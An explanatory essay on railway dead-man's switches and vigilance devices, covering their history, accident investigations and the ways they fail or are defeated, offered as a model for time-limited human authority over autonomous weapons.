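# Dead-man's switches and railway vigilance devices as models for renewable military authority to fire

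## What are dead-man's switches, vigilance devices and heartbeat authority?

A dead-man's switch is a control that stops a machine when the operator lets go of it. A vigilance device stops the machine unless the operator takes a fresh action at intervals. Railways have long used both, mainly to stop a train whose driver has collapsed, fallen asleep or left the controls. Heartbeat authority applies the same rule to weapons, so that permission to fire lapses unless a human renews it at set intervals. It matters most for autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action.

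All these arrangements stop the system when an expected signal doesn't arrive. An ordinary stop button works only when somebody presses it, so it is useless to an operator who is unconscious or can't reach it. A train with a dead-man's switch needs continuing human input to keep running. Whether that amounts to human control depends on what the input shows about the human, a problem railways have dealt with for more than a century.

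### The held handle

New York's first subway motormen trained on a dead-man's switch in 1904. The handle that controlled the motors had a button on top, and the Interborough Rapid Transit Company, in *Electrical and Automatic Air Brake Equipment Instructions* (1904), ordered them to hold it down the whole time the train was set to run forwards or backwards. Holding the button down kept an electrical switch and an air valve closed against their springs. When the motorman let go, the switch opened and cut the current to the motors on every car, and the valve opened and let air out of the brake pipe.

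Letting air out of the train's brake pipe applied the brakes. The pipe ran the length of the train and normally held compressed air at seventy pounds of pressure, and each car carried its own reservoir of air. While the pressure in the pipe held, the brakes stayed off. When it fell, a valve under each car let the reservoir's air into the brake cylinder, which pushed the shoes against the wheels. A burst hose or a parted coupling therefore stopped the train. The dead-man's button also caused the pressure to fall when no hand held it down.

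The button was also useful to a healthy motorman. The company instructed him to release it if the controller handle jammed and would not turn back to "off".

Scientific American, in *The New York Subway Instruction Car* (1904), described the same emergency stop, along with a separate mechanism that tripped the brake if a motorman missed or ignored a stop signal. The button protected against a motorman no longer being at the controls, but he could keep his thumb on it and still misread a signal, so the second mechanism covered that failure.

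Electric trains made the dead-man's switch necessary because they needed no fireman, which left the driver alone in the cab. On a steam locomotive, the fireman shoveled coal and could also take over from the driver. *Death on the Footplate*, in the newspaper archive Papers Past, reports that in August 1957 the driver of an express from Taunton to London collapsed and died at 60 miles an hour. Ronald Giles, the 19-year-old fireman, spent a few seconds trying to revive him, then took the controls, slowed the train gently over two miles while watching the signals, and stopped it alongside the platform at Slough. A dead-man's switch would have braked the train wherever it happened to be, which is safer than letting it run on with nobody driving but much cruder than what Giles did.

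Electric trains had no fire to feed, and the S-Bahn Museum in Berlin explains that one person in the cab was enough. The driver could start an electric suburban train by pressing a control knob with the left hand. *What is the dead man's handle?*, in the popular magazine How It Works, also gives one-person operation as the reason for the device and mentions a 1912 poster, "The Ghostly Driver", that advertised it to the public.

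Main-line railways followed later, as diesel and electric locomotives replaced steam. *1965 manning arrangements*, a British drivers' union statement reproduced on the website Igniting the Flame of Unity, records an agreement to let one person work certain trains on the new locomotives, though steam engines kept their crews of two. A year later a minister told the UK Parliament of "a substantial extension of single manning", and listed it among the changes that had cut railway staff by 30 per cent in six years. The device made this saving tolerable, but safety was plainly not the motive for removing the second person.

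### Why a held pedal was not enough

A driver has to hold a dead-man's control for hours, so designers made it easy to hold. *How It Works* describes a spring weak enough for a resting hand to keep down without effort. But a slumped body can also hold down a control that light. *The SIFA Train Function Safety Circuit* (Peter, Fuchs and colleagues, 1983) says that a man, a dead body or any sufficiently heavy object could work the traditional handle.

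One remedy was to make the pedal respond to both too little and too much pressure. On some Australian suburban trains, the driver had to keep a set pressure on a hand control or foot pedal. Relaxing or increasing that pressure was supposed to apply the brakes, so that the train would stop whether the driver's foot slid off the pedal or their body fell forward onto it. This helps, but not reliably. The ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator, noted that in some circumstances the weight of the lower leg alone could hold the pedal at the correct pressure, even if the driver was incapacitated.

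The more lasting remedy was to stop accepting a steady input at all. A vigilance device requires a change: the driver must release and press again, or do something else that a dead weight cannot. Americans call it an alerter. The German version is Sifa, from the German for "safety driving circuit". Peter and colleagues link its arrival to one-person operation of powerful modern locomotives, and they describe the cycle that the German Federal Railway used at the time. The driver presses a foot pedal, or one of several levers and buttons around the cab, and keeps it down. Then:

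- For up to 30 seconds nothing happens. The driver may release the control briefly at any moment in this period, and pressing it again starts a new cycle.
- At 30 seconds a lamp lights.
- At 32.5 seconds a horn joins the lamp.
- At 35 seconds, if the driver has still not released the control, the train brakes to a stop.

The emergency brake also comes on if the driver releases the pedal for more than 5 seconds, so the Sifa pedal is both a dead-man's switch and a vigilance device. The 5-second limit detects a driver whose foot has slid off, and the 35-second limit detects one whose foot is stuck down. The engineering paper *Simple Vigilance and Deadman Device* likewise treats the two functions as separate and essential.

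At 100 kilometres an hour, a train covers about 140 metres under the 5-second limit and about 970 metres under the 35-second limit. If a driver dies just after pressing the pedal and the driver's leg holds it down, the train runs for nearly a kilometre before the brakes begin to apply. Every device of this kind lets the machine keep running on old permission between the last human act and the stop.

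The time allowed between driver actions varies a good deal today. Austrian freight drivers, who work alone, still keep to a 30-second interval, according to Rail Cargo Group's *Safety driving circuit or the dead man's handle*. Niki Mok gives the delay on Britain's existing device as one minute. The European Union's rolling-stock rules (2025) allow 5 to 60 seconds without driver activity, and each railway must choose and justify its own figure. The rules also explicitly close the old loophole by treating the same action held for too long, with a limit of at most 60 seconds, as a lack of activity. In either case, the train must first warn the driver and then brake.

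### When driving itself resets the clock

Many modern devices restart their timer whenever the driver performs a normal driving task, so a busy driver doesn't need to press a special button. The US rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) lists six such actions: moving the throttle, the dynamic brake handle (which slows the train through its motors), the horn handle, the bell switch or the automatic brake handle, and pressing down the handle of the independent brake (which acts only on the locomotive). At least three of the six must work as resets at any time, and the device must also have a manual reset.

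If the engineer (the American term for the driver) touches none of these within the set time, a series of escalating alarms begins. The engineer can silence them by changing one of the controls or pressing the reset. Otherwise the brakes apply automatically, which the rule calls a penalty brake application, and the train stops.

The list can be longer on Australian locomotives. ATSB's 2024 safety report *Concern regarding a vigilance timing cycle* includes one that adds the headlight switch, ditch lights and windscreen wipers. The report also cites an Australian standard whose examples include freight locomotives that vary the interval randomly between 25 and 45 seconds, so that the driver cannot settle into a fixed rhythm.

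Resets of this kind seem more trustworthy than a button press, because a driver who eases the throttle before a curve is responding to something outside the cab and not just to the device. But they help only when there is driving to do. The person who raised the Australian concern pointed out that crews on long hauls seldom touch the listed controls, so the system relies entirely on the button for hours at a stretch.

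### Renewing permission to fire

In a military equivalent, a commander at a distant console replaces the driver in the cab, and an armed vehicle guarding a bridge replaces the train. The vehicle can select targets and fire on them by itself. Under heartbeat authority, it may do so for ten minutes after the commander last renews its authority, and then it must hold fire.

Suppose the commander gives permission at 14:00 and renews it at 14:08. The renewal is the human act that extends the permission, and the interval is the ten minutes that permission lasts unless renewed. Permission now runs until 14:18. At 14:10 civilians start to cross the bridge and the enemy jams the radio. The commander wants the vehicle to stop but can't tell it to. With an ordinary stop command, the vehicle would keep firing until a message got through, perhaps for the rest of the day. With heartbeat authority, the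 permission lapses at 14:18 because no valid renewal has arrived, and the vehicle stops firing. The machine's default on lapse is what it does after permission lapses. A train brakes, this vehicle holds fire, and an aircraft's default might include flying home.

The advantage is that loss of contact ends the permission automatically. The drawback is that, for eight minutes in the example, the vehicle could still fire based on a decision its commander had already abandoned. The Sifa driver's kilometre results from the same kind of delay, but the delay here is longer.

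The word "heartbeat" can mislead here because engineers also use it for an automatic message that one computer sends another to show that it is still running. This kind of message, a link heartbeat, shows only that the radio link and the distant computer are working. If designers let it extend permission to fire, the weapon would stop when the radio failed but not when the commander walked away.

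### Four things a renewal might prove

A renewal that arrives on time is evidence of something, but of what varies from one design to the next. There are four candidates, in rising order of how much they establish:

1. The link works.
2. Someone is present.
3. That person is attentive.
4. That person has judged that firing should stay permitted.

Proof of the link is rarely needed in an ordinary cab, because the driver sits beside the equipment. When the operator is miles away, the link needs separate proof, and a link heartbeat is enough to provide it.

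The held handle was meant to confirm that the driver was present. A newspaper note of June 1931 describes it as a guard against a driver's illness or sudden death (Papers Past, 1931). The handle detects only pressure, from which the company infers a living person. The lower leg resting on the Australian pedal shows how that inference can be wrong.

Vigilance devices are meant to check attention, at least in the United States. The Federal Railroad Administration, in the Federal Register (2012), described the alerter as a way to verify that the engineer "remains vigilant and capable", and the legal definition, which OMB.report reproduces in *49 CFR 229*, refers to "continuous, active locomotive engineer attentiveness". The European rule refers only to the driver's activity, which is probably more accurate because the equipment senses activity, and attention has to be inferred from it. That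 inference is shaky, since Peter and colleagues recorded people who worked the Sifa pedal on schedule while drifting in and out of light sleep. A reflex renewal is one that someone makes on time without attention to what it renews.

An alert driver can press the pedal while watching the track without ever considering whether the train should be running, and none of the railway rules above requires that judgment. A commander renewing permission to fire would need to make a similar judgment every time, considering whether the targets are still the right ones and whether anyone else has entered the area. If an alert commander who has not looked at the bridge since 14:00 taps a screen to renew permission, the tap shows that the link works and that someone is at the console, paying some attention to the clock, but not that anyone has decided the shooting should continue.

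The rest of the text covers which of these four things a given device can show, beginning with attention, which railways have tested most thoroughly.

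## Does pressing the button on time show that the driver is paying attention?

Pressing the button on time shows that the driver was able to press it, but not that the driver was properly awake. After a fatal collision in Iowa, investigators concluded that a sleeping engineer had probably roused just long enough to silence the alarm. Drivers who are wide awake can also press without taking in what the alarm is about. How often either happens is much less clear, and some of the evidence is weaker than it first appears.

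### A pedal that becomes second nature

Peter and colleagues began their study of the Sifa by informally interviewing about 50 German train drivers. The researchers pressed less hard when a driver seemed to regard the subject as a professional taboo, so the answers may understate the problem. The drivers ranked shift work as their main source of stress, closely followed by monotony. They agreed that the hardest runs were night trains that kept a constant high speed for hours, such as long-distance freights.

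They said that deep sleep at the controls was rare but drowsiness was fairly common. Some described drivers whose eyes had closed, whose heads had dropped or who were snoring, but who still worked the pedal a few times before the first horn sounded. All of them reported a training effect, operating the Sifa "instinctively" after a couple of days and as "second nature" after several months.

Observation in the cab supported this. Most drivers pressed the button at their own steady rhythm, usually every 10 to 20 seconds, although the lamp would not have lit until 30 seconds had passed. They kept this rhythm even while concentrating on driving. A driver who presses every 15 seconds does so 240 times an hour, and it's hard to see how each press could be a separate, considered act.

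The researchers noted that if drowsiness was common and the Sifa detected it, trains should have been stopping far more often than they were. An earlier expert inquiry, with a very large sample of drivers, had found that horn warnings were infrequent and forced stops extremely rare. According to the drivers, most of these stops came during slow running and shunting, when the work itself made the pedal harder to attend to, so the device seems to have been triggered more often by busy drivers than by sleepy ones.

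The same research group had already tried the Sifa in cars, in work that Fruhstorfer and others published in 1977. People drove monotonous routes at night with a simulated Sifa while the experimenters recorded their brain waves and blink lengths. Both measures showed phases of reduced alertness, and the driving became markedly worse, yet even people with no Sifa training operated the device satisfactorily. These runs are in one respect more telling than the later laboratory work, because the drivers had a real main task and the researchers could watch their performance deteriorate while they kept operating the device. The researchers could not repeat the experiment on locomotives, partly for technical reasons and partly because the railway authorities gave too little support.

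### Light sleep in the silent chamber

In the laboratory experiment, Peter and colleagues wanted subjects who were drowsy enough for their brain waves to show it but could still press a pedal. Each subject spent 160 minutes in a dark, silent chamber with an original Sifa pedal and an original 85-decibel horn, timed as on a train. Scalp electrodes recorded an electroencephalogram (EEG), which shows the slow waves of drowsiness and sleep and the faster waves of waking. Subjects first had to tell apart several uneventful video recordings, a sham task that demanded close attention and helped to tire them. They then closed their eyes and had only the pedal to operate.

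The researchers left out any simulated driving because, with two tasks, they couldn't have known which one the subject was treating as more important. But a person with nothing else to do can devote whatever alertness remains to the pedal, and a silent chamber is more likely to make someone sleepy than most cabs are. The experiment therefore shows what a drowsy person can do, but gives little evidence of what drivers usually do.

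In one session, the subject's EEG was full of the slow activity that marks deep drowsiness and light sleep. The subject still pressed the button in a fairly stable rhythm, at intervals well under 20 seconds, and received no warnings.

More detailed recordings from another subject showed how this was possible. Shortly before the foot moved, the slow waves gave way to a burst of faster ones, a brief arousal. The subject released the pedal, stayed roused for several seconds and often fell back asleep. Once, the subject slept through the 2.5 seconds of the lamp and the start of the horn, then roused in the same way and responded. The arousal looked much the same whether the horn caused it or it occurred unprompted.

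The subjects woke briefly to press the pedal and then fell asleep again, in time with the cycle. Peter and colleagues suggested that the horn and the threat of an emergency stop are unpleasant enough to condition the body to wake before either occurs. They judged that alertness between presses fell so low that an adequate reaction to anything unexpected was extremely unlikely.

The paper presents sample recordings but doesn't report how many subjects did this or for what share of the time. The researchers wrote that the results "do not allow general conclusions" and promised a quantified study of experienced drivers. *Occupational performance of a paced secondary task under conditions of sensory deprivation* (Peter, Cassell and Ehrig, 1990) cites a second Sifa paper from 1983, whose subtitle describes the "inefficiency of a paced secondary task as a vigilance monitor". In a companion paper,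 Peter, Cassel and colleagues (1990) examined the influence of professional training by comparing, under extreme monotony, 12 truck drivers with 12 train drivers who knew the Sifa well. The car runs had already suggested that people can manage without such training.

### How a reflex renewal works

A driver's ability to press the button by reflex depends on three features of the task. The action never changes, so practice makes it nearly effortless. The interval is regular, so the body can learn to time it. Missing the deadline sets off a loud noise and then stops the train, which gives even a very tired driver a reason to keep pressing.

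To measure vigilance, psychologists ask people to watch for rare, barely noticeable signals that come at random, and record how detection declines over time. The Sifa's cycle is regular and its horn is loud, so Peter and colleagues doubted from the start that it could serve as a vigilance test.

Reflex renewals come in two forms. In the self-timed form, the driver presses before any alarm, as the German drivers did every 10 to 20 seconds. In the prompted form, the driver drifts off, the alarm sounds and the driver silences it. A self-timed press looks the same in the record whether the driver was scanning the line or dozing. A prompted press leaves a delay that somebody could measure afterwards, but the device accepts the press whether it comes in the first second or the last.

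### Sugar Valley, 1990

At about 3:13 a.m. on 9 August 1990, a Norfolk Southern freight train passed a stop signal at the end of a siding near Sugar Valley, Georgia, and struck another freight train nearly head-on, killing three people. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's official report, *Collision and Derailment of Norfolk Southern Train 188 with Norfolk Southern Train* (1991), the engineer had been awake for about 17 and a half hours. He remembered calling out the red signal to the conductor. His next memory was of the signal and the other train's headlight, and he could only suppose that he had nodded off in between.

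The locomotive had a working alerter, and the engineer testified that it went off about midway through the siding and that he reset it. The investigators found that he could have done this in his sleep "by a simple reflex action". Donald Tepas, an expert on sleep loss, had testified at an earlier hearing that sleepers can respond to very intense or particularly meaningful stimuli. The alerter's lights were bright enough to see through closed eyelids in a dark cab, and touching the windscreen wiper switch would have reset it.

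No instrument recorded such a reset, and the investigators' figures make it doubtful that one happened in the last minute. The engineer last moved the throttle about 2,500 feet before the point of collision, at about 26 miles an hour, which restarted the alerter's timer. At that speed, the lights came on after 60 seconds, the whistle followed 10 seconds later, and the brakes applied after 87 to 90 seconds. The investigators calculated that the train took 60 seconds to cover 2,376 feet, so the lights should have come on before the crash. But the engineer put the brakes into emergency 9.5 seconds before the crash, about 55 seconds after he moved the throttle. On these rounded figures, he braked a few seconds before the lights were due, so he had no final alarm to cancel.

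The throttle record is better evidence of how alert the engineer was. He entered the siding, where the limit was 25 miles an hour, at 38, then let the train slow to about 20 and had to open the throttle fully to recover. The National Transportation Safety Board took this clumsy handling as a sign that he was already struggling to stay awake. Each throttle movement also reset the alerter's timer, so he was probably close to sleep even when his driving reset it. The investigators could not determine his exact state, and their statement of probable cause reads "asleep, distracted, or inattentive".

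### Red Oak, 2011

The Red Oak collision is much better documented. On 17 April 2011, a BNSF coal train ran into the back of a standing maintenance train near Red Oak, Iowa, killing the coal train's engineer and conductor. The coal train had passed a red signal that allowed it to continue only slowly enough to stop within half the distance the crew could see. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of BNSF Coal Train With the Rear End of Standing BNSF* (2012) includes second-by-second data from the locomotive's event recorder.

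The alerter sounded after about two minutes without activity at the controls. A strobe flashed for five seconds, then a horn joined it and grew louder. This happened three times in the last quarter of an hour.

| Alarm began | Engineer pressed reset | Next movement of the controls |
|---|---|---|
| 6:42:56 | 6:43:02 | Throttle, 3 seconds later |
| 6:48:11 | 6:48:18 | Throttle, 37 seconds later |
| 6:53:02 | 6:53:09 | Throttle, 2 and 3 seconds later |

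After the last of these movements, nobody touched the controls. The train sped up from 18 to 23 miles an hour. The rear of the standing train was in view for about 43 seconds, and the trains collided at 6:55:05, about seven seconds before the next alarm was due.

The investigators concluded that both crew members had fallen asleep from fatigue. They noticed that the engineer never responded to the strobe alone and pressed the button each time only after the horn had sounded for two or three seconds. They thought the horn most likely woke him long enough to press the button, but not long enough to take proper control of the train. They compared alerters used this way to "snooze alarms".

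Drifting in and out of sleep fits the record better than 12 minutes of unbroken sleep. Between the second and third alarms, the engineer moved the throttle three times and spent two minutes sanding the rails for grip. For part of the approach he held the train at 11 or 12 miles an hour, which suited the signal he had passed. No witness or recording showed the crew asleep, so the finding that they slept rests on their work schedules, their medical risks and their failure to act.

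The National Transportation Safety Board drew on its inquiry into a 2004 collision at Macdona, Texas, to explain how an engineer could keep operating the controls yet fail to respond to signals. Adjusting the controls and resetting the alerter are "highly practiced, nearly reflexive, motor responses" that need little thought. Working out what a signal requires takes more thought, and an engineer who is falling asleep loses that ability sooner. This explanation fits the Marburg recordings well, but it has to remain a hypothesis about what was happening in the mind of an engineer who died.

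### Awake, with a finger on the button

A driver can press the button by reflex even when awake. *Evaluation of Habituation to Alerts in Locomotive Cabs* (Ozdemir, Pirooz and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a 2004 Italian study by Pasquini, Rizzo and Save of a case in which a driver missed a stop signal despite an audible warning that the driver had to acknowledge with a button. The researchers found that many experienced drivers kept a finger on the button so that they could silence the warning as soon as it sounded, and that many pressed it without looking at the screen that showed what the warning meant.

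The Italian researchers blamed the warnings, which were usually uninformative and often inaccurate. A driver who has learned that the sound seldom matters gains nothing from studying it, and silencing it quickly removes a distraction. These drivers were alert and must have had excellent reactions, but they were reacting to the noise and could fail to read the signal it referred to.

The evidence for Britain is thinner. Mok (2024) judges in *System Analysis on Driver Monitoring System for Mainline Railway* that periodic acknowledgement "easily becomes a routine gesture", but did not measure this. Mok's description of the equipment also suggests that a single unthinking press may count twice as evidence of attention. When a British train approaches a restrictive signal, a warning sounds in the cab and the driver must press a button to acknowledge it. The vigilance device counts that press as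 a sign of activity, so a driver who cancels the warning out of habit satisfies the device too.

### A simulator study that found no habituation

The best recent evidence on the other side is an experiment that Ozdemir and colleagues ran for the US Federal Railroad Administration to look for habituation, a weakening response to a repeated stimulus. Nine experienced locomotive engineers each drove the same freight route in a full-sized simulator for four to six hours. The researchers treated the first run as a trial and analysed the other eight, with more than 43 hours of video.

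If habituation has weakened a person's response to a familiar sound, an unfamiliar sound should restore it, whereas a tired person stays slow. The researchers therefore played novel tones at various points along the route, predicting that engineers would answer the alerter more and more slowly between novel tones and speed up again after each one.

A study of 288 presses of the alerter button found that engineers did not respond faster after a novel tone. Their last response before the tone took 3.52 seconds on average and their first response after it took 3.75, a difference that was not statistically significant. The engineers acknowledged every alerter in time, and the train never braked automatically.

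The researchers themselves doubted that a simulator could have shown habituation. The route and rules were unfamiliar, strangers were watching, and several engineers reported being more attentive than on a normal day. A laptop also played reminder tones meant only for the staff, but the engineers could hear them over the radio and started responding to them. These tones added 10 to 13 sounds per session, so some engineers heard twice as many unfamiliar sounds as planned and had less time in between to get used to the alerter. The researchers recommended repeating the work on real locomotives during ordinary runs.

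Even in a better simulator, measuring how fast people pressed the button, as the study did, could not show whether they were paying attention to anything beyond the alerter. People can press very quickly by reflex, and the Italian drivers with a finger on the button would have passed this test easily. A steady reaction time is still good evidence that engineers have not begun to ignore the alerter.

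Other figures from the study suggest that the gap is real. The researchers asked the engineers to press a different button whenever they heard one of the planned novel tones. The same eight men who answered every alerter responded to 59 of 68 of these tones, or 87 per cent. Video of many of the misses shows the driver busy with something else, such as sounding the horn or writing down an order. Missing an artificial tone in a simulator is not a serious failing, but it does show that a driver can answer every familiar prompt and still miss other signals.

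The study also provides a rough baseline for the Red Oak engineer's response times. The simulator's alerter showed a silent five-second countdown before sounding, and all eight engineers averaged less than five seconds, so they usually pressed the button before the sound began. The Red Oak engineer took seven or eight seconds on all three occasions. The comparison is loose because the two warning displays were different, but it supports the investigators' view that his delay was abnormal.

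### The collisions that did not happen

Accident investigators see the trains that the alerter failed to stop. No report is written when the horn wakes a driver who then stays awake for the rest of the shift, or when a train brakes to a stop on an empty line because its driver has collapsed. Even a large collection of collisions therefore can't show that alerters do little good.

The National Transportation Safety Board has argued several times that an alerter would have helped. After two Conrail freight trains collided in Pennsylvania in 1988, it concluded that a modern device would have stopped the train. At Anding, Mississippi, in 2005, a northbound freight train without an alerter passed a stop signal and collided head-on with another train, killing everyone on both crews. An alerter would have activated four or five times in the four minutes before the collision, and the investigators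 thought it unlikely that the engineer could have reset it each time by reflex without becoming more aware.

The Marburg recordings count against that reasoning, since one subject pressed every few seconds through light sleep without needing a warning. But that person had nothing else to do and a rhythm to follow. At Anding, a loud alarm every minute might well have woken one of the two people in the cab. However, three such alarms in 12 minutes and a colleague beside him were not enough to rouse the Red Oak engineer.

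Nobody seems to have estimated how many collisions alerters prevent. The closest figure is from Charles Oman and Andrew Liu, whose work the Red Oak report cites. One major freight railroad told researchers that alerters had stopped a train four times in the first half of 2006 because the engineer had not responded. Oman and Liu scaled this up to the whole US network and estimated several dozen stops a year. Some of those trains might otherwise have hit something, but most probably would not have. The estimate also leaves out engineers whom the alarm woke in time, and those cases may account for most of the benefit.

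According to the same report, a federal working group found that lack of alertness was a probable factor in nearly 30 per cent of the collisions it studied over five years, and about 70 per cent of the locomotives in those collisions had alerters. To judge whether the alerters helped, we would also need to know what share of all train running locomotives with alerters accounted for. If that share was also 70 per cent, trains with alerters had these collisions at the same rate as trains without them, and the device made no visible difference. If the share was 90 per cent, their rate was only about a quarter as high. If it was 50 per cent, their rate was more than twice as high, perhaps because railroads fitted alerters to the trains most at risk.

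The lack of a figure for how well alerters work is a reason for caution about both relying on them and dismissing them. An alerter almost certainly stops some trains whose drivers have collapsed or fallen deeply asleep, because those drivers don't press the button. Its value against drowsiness is much less certain.

### Three different failures

Habituation is only one of the three failures described above, though people often use the word for all of them. Each failure leaves a different trace in the record.

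Habituation proper means that the driver responds to the alarm later and later, or stops responding. A vigilance device handles this fairly well, because it stops the train if the driver ignores the alarm for long enough, and anyone who studied the delays could detect the decline early. Ozdemir and colleagues looked for this kind of habituation and did not find it.

A drowsy driver can press the button on time automatically, yet be unable to deal with a surprise. The Marburg recordings demonstrate this, and Red Oak is the most convincing example among accidents. The device can't detect the problem from the press alone. Since Sugar Valley, investigators have asked for an alerter that drivers cannot reset by reflex, and the Federal Railroad Administration (2026) has sponsored simulator tests of systems that monitor the driver's state instead of waiting for a button press.

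The remaining failure is inattention in a driver who is awake. Mok reproduces a five-level scale of driver readiness that separates this failure from the others. Drivers on the lowest level are asleep, incapacitated or dead, those on the next level are awake but drowsy, and those on the middle level are sufficiently alert but not attending to the train. A driver on the middle level can press a button promptly for hours. Mok also describes "highway hypnosis", in which people on a familiar route react to what is in front of them but don't remember whole stretches of the journey. This matters more on a railway than on a road, because train drivers use their knowledge of where they are to interpret the next signal.

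British figures that Mok cites suggest that a device built to detect collapse would miss many lapses of attention. Problems of alertness and attention contributed to 49 per cent of the occasions on which trains passed signals at danger, while incapacitated or sleeping drivers accounted for another 4 per cent. The larger figure includes both drowsy and distracted drivers, so it doesn't show how many were fully awake.

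Having too little to do may be one cause of inattention. TRL's *A pilot study of low workload in train drivers* describes cognitive underload, which occurs when a task demands so little that people perform it worse, and warns that railway jobs are becoming more supervisory. The study tested a remedy in which an experimenter asked drivers spoken questions about the driving task. These questions at least direct drivers' attention back to the train rather than to a vigilance button.

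This last failure is the most likely to recur with heartbeat authority, because a commander at a console will seldom be asleep but may well be watching a second vehicle or listening to the radio when the prompt to renew appears.

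## How do people and machines defeat these devices?

A device is defeated when something satisfies it without the human act it exists to require. A driver who presses the button half asleep is still pressing it, but the signal that keeps the train running can also come from the weight of an unconscious driver, an object that somebody has deliberately put in place, another machine in the cab, or an exception that the designers built into the device.

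The remedy depends on the source of the signal. Disciplining drivers does not help when a driver has collapsed, and a device that a dead weight cannot defeat may still accept a signal from an automatic horn.

### An unconscious body: Waterfall, 2003

On 31 January 2003, a four-car train from Sydney to Port Kembla overturned on a curve south of Waterfall station in New South Wales (NSW), killing the driver and six of the 47 passengers. The train was travelling at about 117 kilometres an hour where the limit was 60, and any speed above about 110 was enough to overturn it. The NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation* found it highly probable that the driver had become incapacitated soon after leaving the station, possibly because of a heart problem, with the controls set to full power.

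The train was a Tangara, a type that entered service in 1988. The driver could keep its dead-man's switch from triggering either by twisting and holding a handle or by keeping a foot pedal in its central position, pressing neither too lightly nor too hard. The weight of a heavy leg could defeat the pedal because holding it in position took much less force than moving it there.

The investigators measured the pedals on this train and on five others. Setting a pedal took between 83.8 and 95.6 newtons, roughly the weight of nine kilograms. It then stayed set until the force fell to between 39.4 and 54.4 newtons, about the weight of four to five and a half kilograms. A driver therefore had to press firmly only once, and a resting leg could then hold the pedal in place. The specification gave no minimum release force.

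The investigators tested whether an unconscious driver could have kept the pedal set by having three police officers of the driver's height and build act out incapacitation in a simulator. Anyone over 110 kilograms with both feet well forward on the pedal kept it set with the weight of their legs alone. A volunteer of the driver's weight, about 118 kilograms, could do so with one foot if he crossed his legs, or by wedging his knees under the console or his feet under a heater. Tests on a real train confirmed the results. The twist handle was harder to hold by accident. A limp hand sometimes kept it set, but the investigators couldn't repeat this reliably.

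The pedal on the crashed train still worked correctly afterwards. Drivers tested their pedals every day, and every 90 days a maintenance engineer pressed each one with a foot until a light came on. These tests showed that the pedal responded when someone operated it deliberately, but nobody routinely tested whether it would release under a limp foot.

State Rail, the operator, had known of the problem for more than 14 years. In November 1988, an instructor told the manager of the Tangara project that resting both legs well forward on the pedal was enough to keep it set. Jamming the feet under the heater also worked. The manufacturer replied in December 1990 that it could not reproduce the effect. In March 1991, it accepted that the effect was theoretically possible, but only for a driver heavier than 115 kilograms. The driver who died at Waterfall weighed 118 kilograms.

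According to the World Socialist Web Site (2004), a partisan outlet reporting on the public inquiry, at least three reports by outside experts between 1992 and 1996 also called the pedal inadequate, warned about an unconscious driver's leg and urged State Rail to add a vigilance device. *NSW State Rail failed to manage safety*, in the trade publication Rail Express, reports that the inquiry found management did nothing to correct the fault.

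State Rail already had vigilance devices on its locomotives and several other types of train, and had studied fitting them to the Tangaras. The official investigators did not find that anyone had weighed the danger and accepted it. State Rail kept no coordinated register of hazards. With one, somebody would have had to assess the 1988 warning and record a decision. State Rail's medical standards for drivers were based on the assumption that the dead-man's switch was infallible. Five days after the crash, a driver reported that a foot wedged under the heater could override the pedal, and State Rail treated this as a new discovery in its internal papers.

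A vigilance device would probably have prevented the overturning, though with little time to spare. The train overturned about 70 seconds after full power was applied. A study for the inquiry concluded that the type fitted to State Rail's double-deck intercity trains, which acts sooner at higher speeds, would have slowed the train below the speed at which it tipped. Simpler devices took at least 60 seconds to run through their warnings, and the investigators cautioned that on another stretch of line a train could overturn before any vigilance device acted.

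The remaining safeguard was a guard at the rear who could apply an emergency brake, but nobody had trained him to recognise when the train was speeding. The train's two data recorders were not yet in use, so the account of the driver's leg on the pedal is inferred from his weight, the simulations and the fact that the brakes never came on.

### Why a robot's switch has three positions

Industrial robots can be controlled with a hand-held switch that works like the Tangara pedal. A technician who has to stand near a moving robot to program it carries a control unit with an enabling switch, which permits movement only while the technician holds it in a middle position. Letting go of the switch or squeezing it all the way in stops the robot.

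Releasing the switch and squeezing it hard must both stop the robot because nobody can predict what a frightened or injured person's hand will do. Someone who faints or jumps back will probably drop the switch. Someone pinned against a wall by the robot or receiving an electric shock may clench it, and with a two-position switch that would let the robot keep moving. After a full squeeze, easing back to the middle doesn't restart the robot. The technician has to release the switch completely and press again, so a hand that relaxes after a spasm can't renew permission by accident.

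This works better with a hand control than it did with the foot pedal at Waterfall, because a limp hand tends to open, whereas a limp leg keeps pressing with its own weight. But holding the middle position takes only a certain amount of force or travel, which a clamp or a piece of tape can supply as well as a person can.

### A deliberate weight: Hinton, 1986

The Waterfall investigators also found that people were defeating the Tangara pedal on purpose. Some drivers knew of colleagues who wedged the stick of a red signal flag between the desk and the pedal. The rear cab of the crashed train had wear marks that fitted a flagstick, and so did all 29 other cars the investigators sampled at random. In eight of those 29, somebody had added a gum-like substance, apparently to stop the stick slipping. Maintenance staff may have made some of the marks, but the investigators thought drivers were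 the more likely cause. The marks don't show how often anyone used a stick with passengers aboard. The investigators found no evidence that the Waterfall driver had wedged the pedal.

The same practice was at issue in a Canadian collision on 8 February 1986, when a Canadian National (CN) freight train ran past a stop signal near Hinton, Alberta, and hit a passenger train, killing 23 people. Neither train braked. The freight train's leading locomotive had a dead-man's pedal, which sounded a whistle if the engineer's foot came up and applied the brakes six seconds later. Foisy (1986), in *Report of the Commission of Inquiry into the Hinton Train Collision*, concluded that engineers routinely disabled this pedal, which they could do by placing a weight on it.

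Nobody could establish whether the engineer, Jack Hudson, had put a weight on the pedal that morning. Colleagues said they did not know his habits. A weight would explain why the train ran on for so long without braking, but the same could have happened if Hudson had died or fallen asleep with his foot resting on the pedal. He was in poor health, and Foisy could not rule out a heart attack or a stroke. Hudson had also slept for at most three and a half hours before the trip.

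In 1985, federal inspectors checked the dead-man's pedals on 5,341 Canadian locomotives and found that 750 of them, or 14 per cent, had been disabled. In 524 cases, the seal on a valve that disconnects the pedal was broken or missing. The proportion out on the line may well have been higher, because crews avoided blocking the pedal when a supervisor was riding with them.

Engineers blocked the pedal partly because holding it down for hours is tiring. But some left it blocked for entire trips, which suggests that they wanted more than a short rest. Foisy largely blamed what he called the culture of the "railroader". Workers were respected for enduring long hours and for not reporting a colleague's violations or health problems, and they lost respect if they asked for rest. Safety rules had become "background" and ritual. An official who examined evidence from the crews moving trains in the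 area that morning found 19 possible rule violations. Other employees could see many of these violations but apparently weren't concerned.

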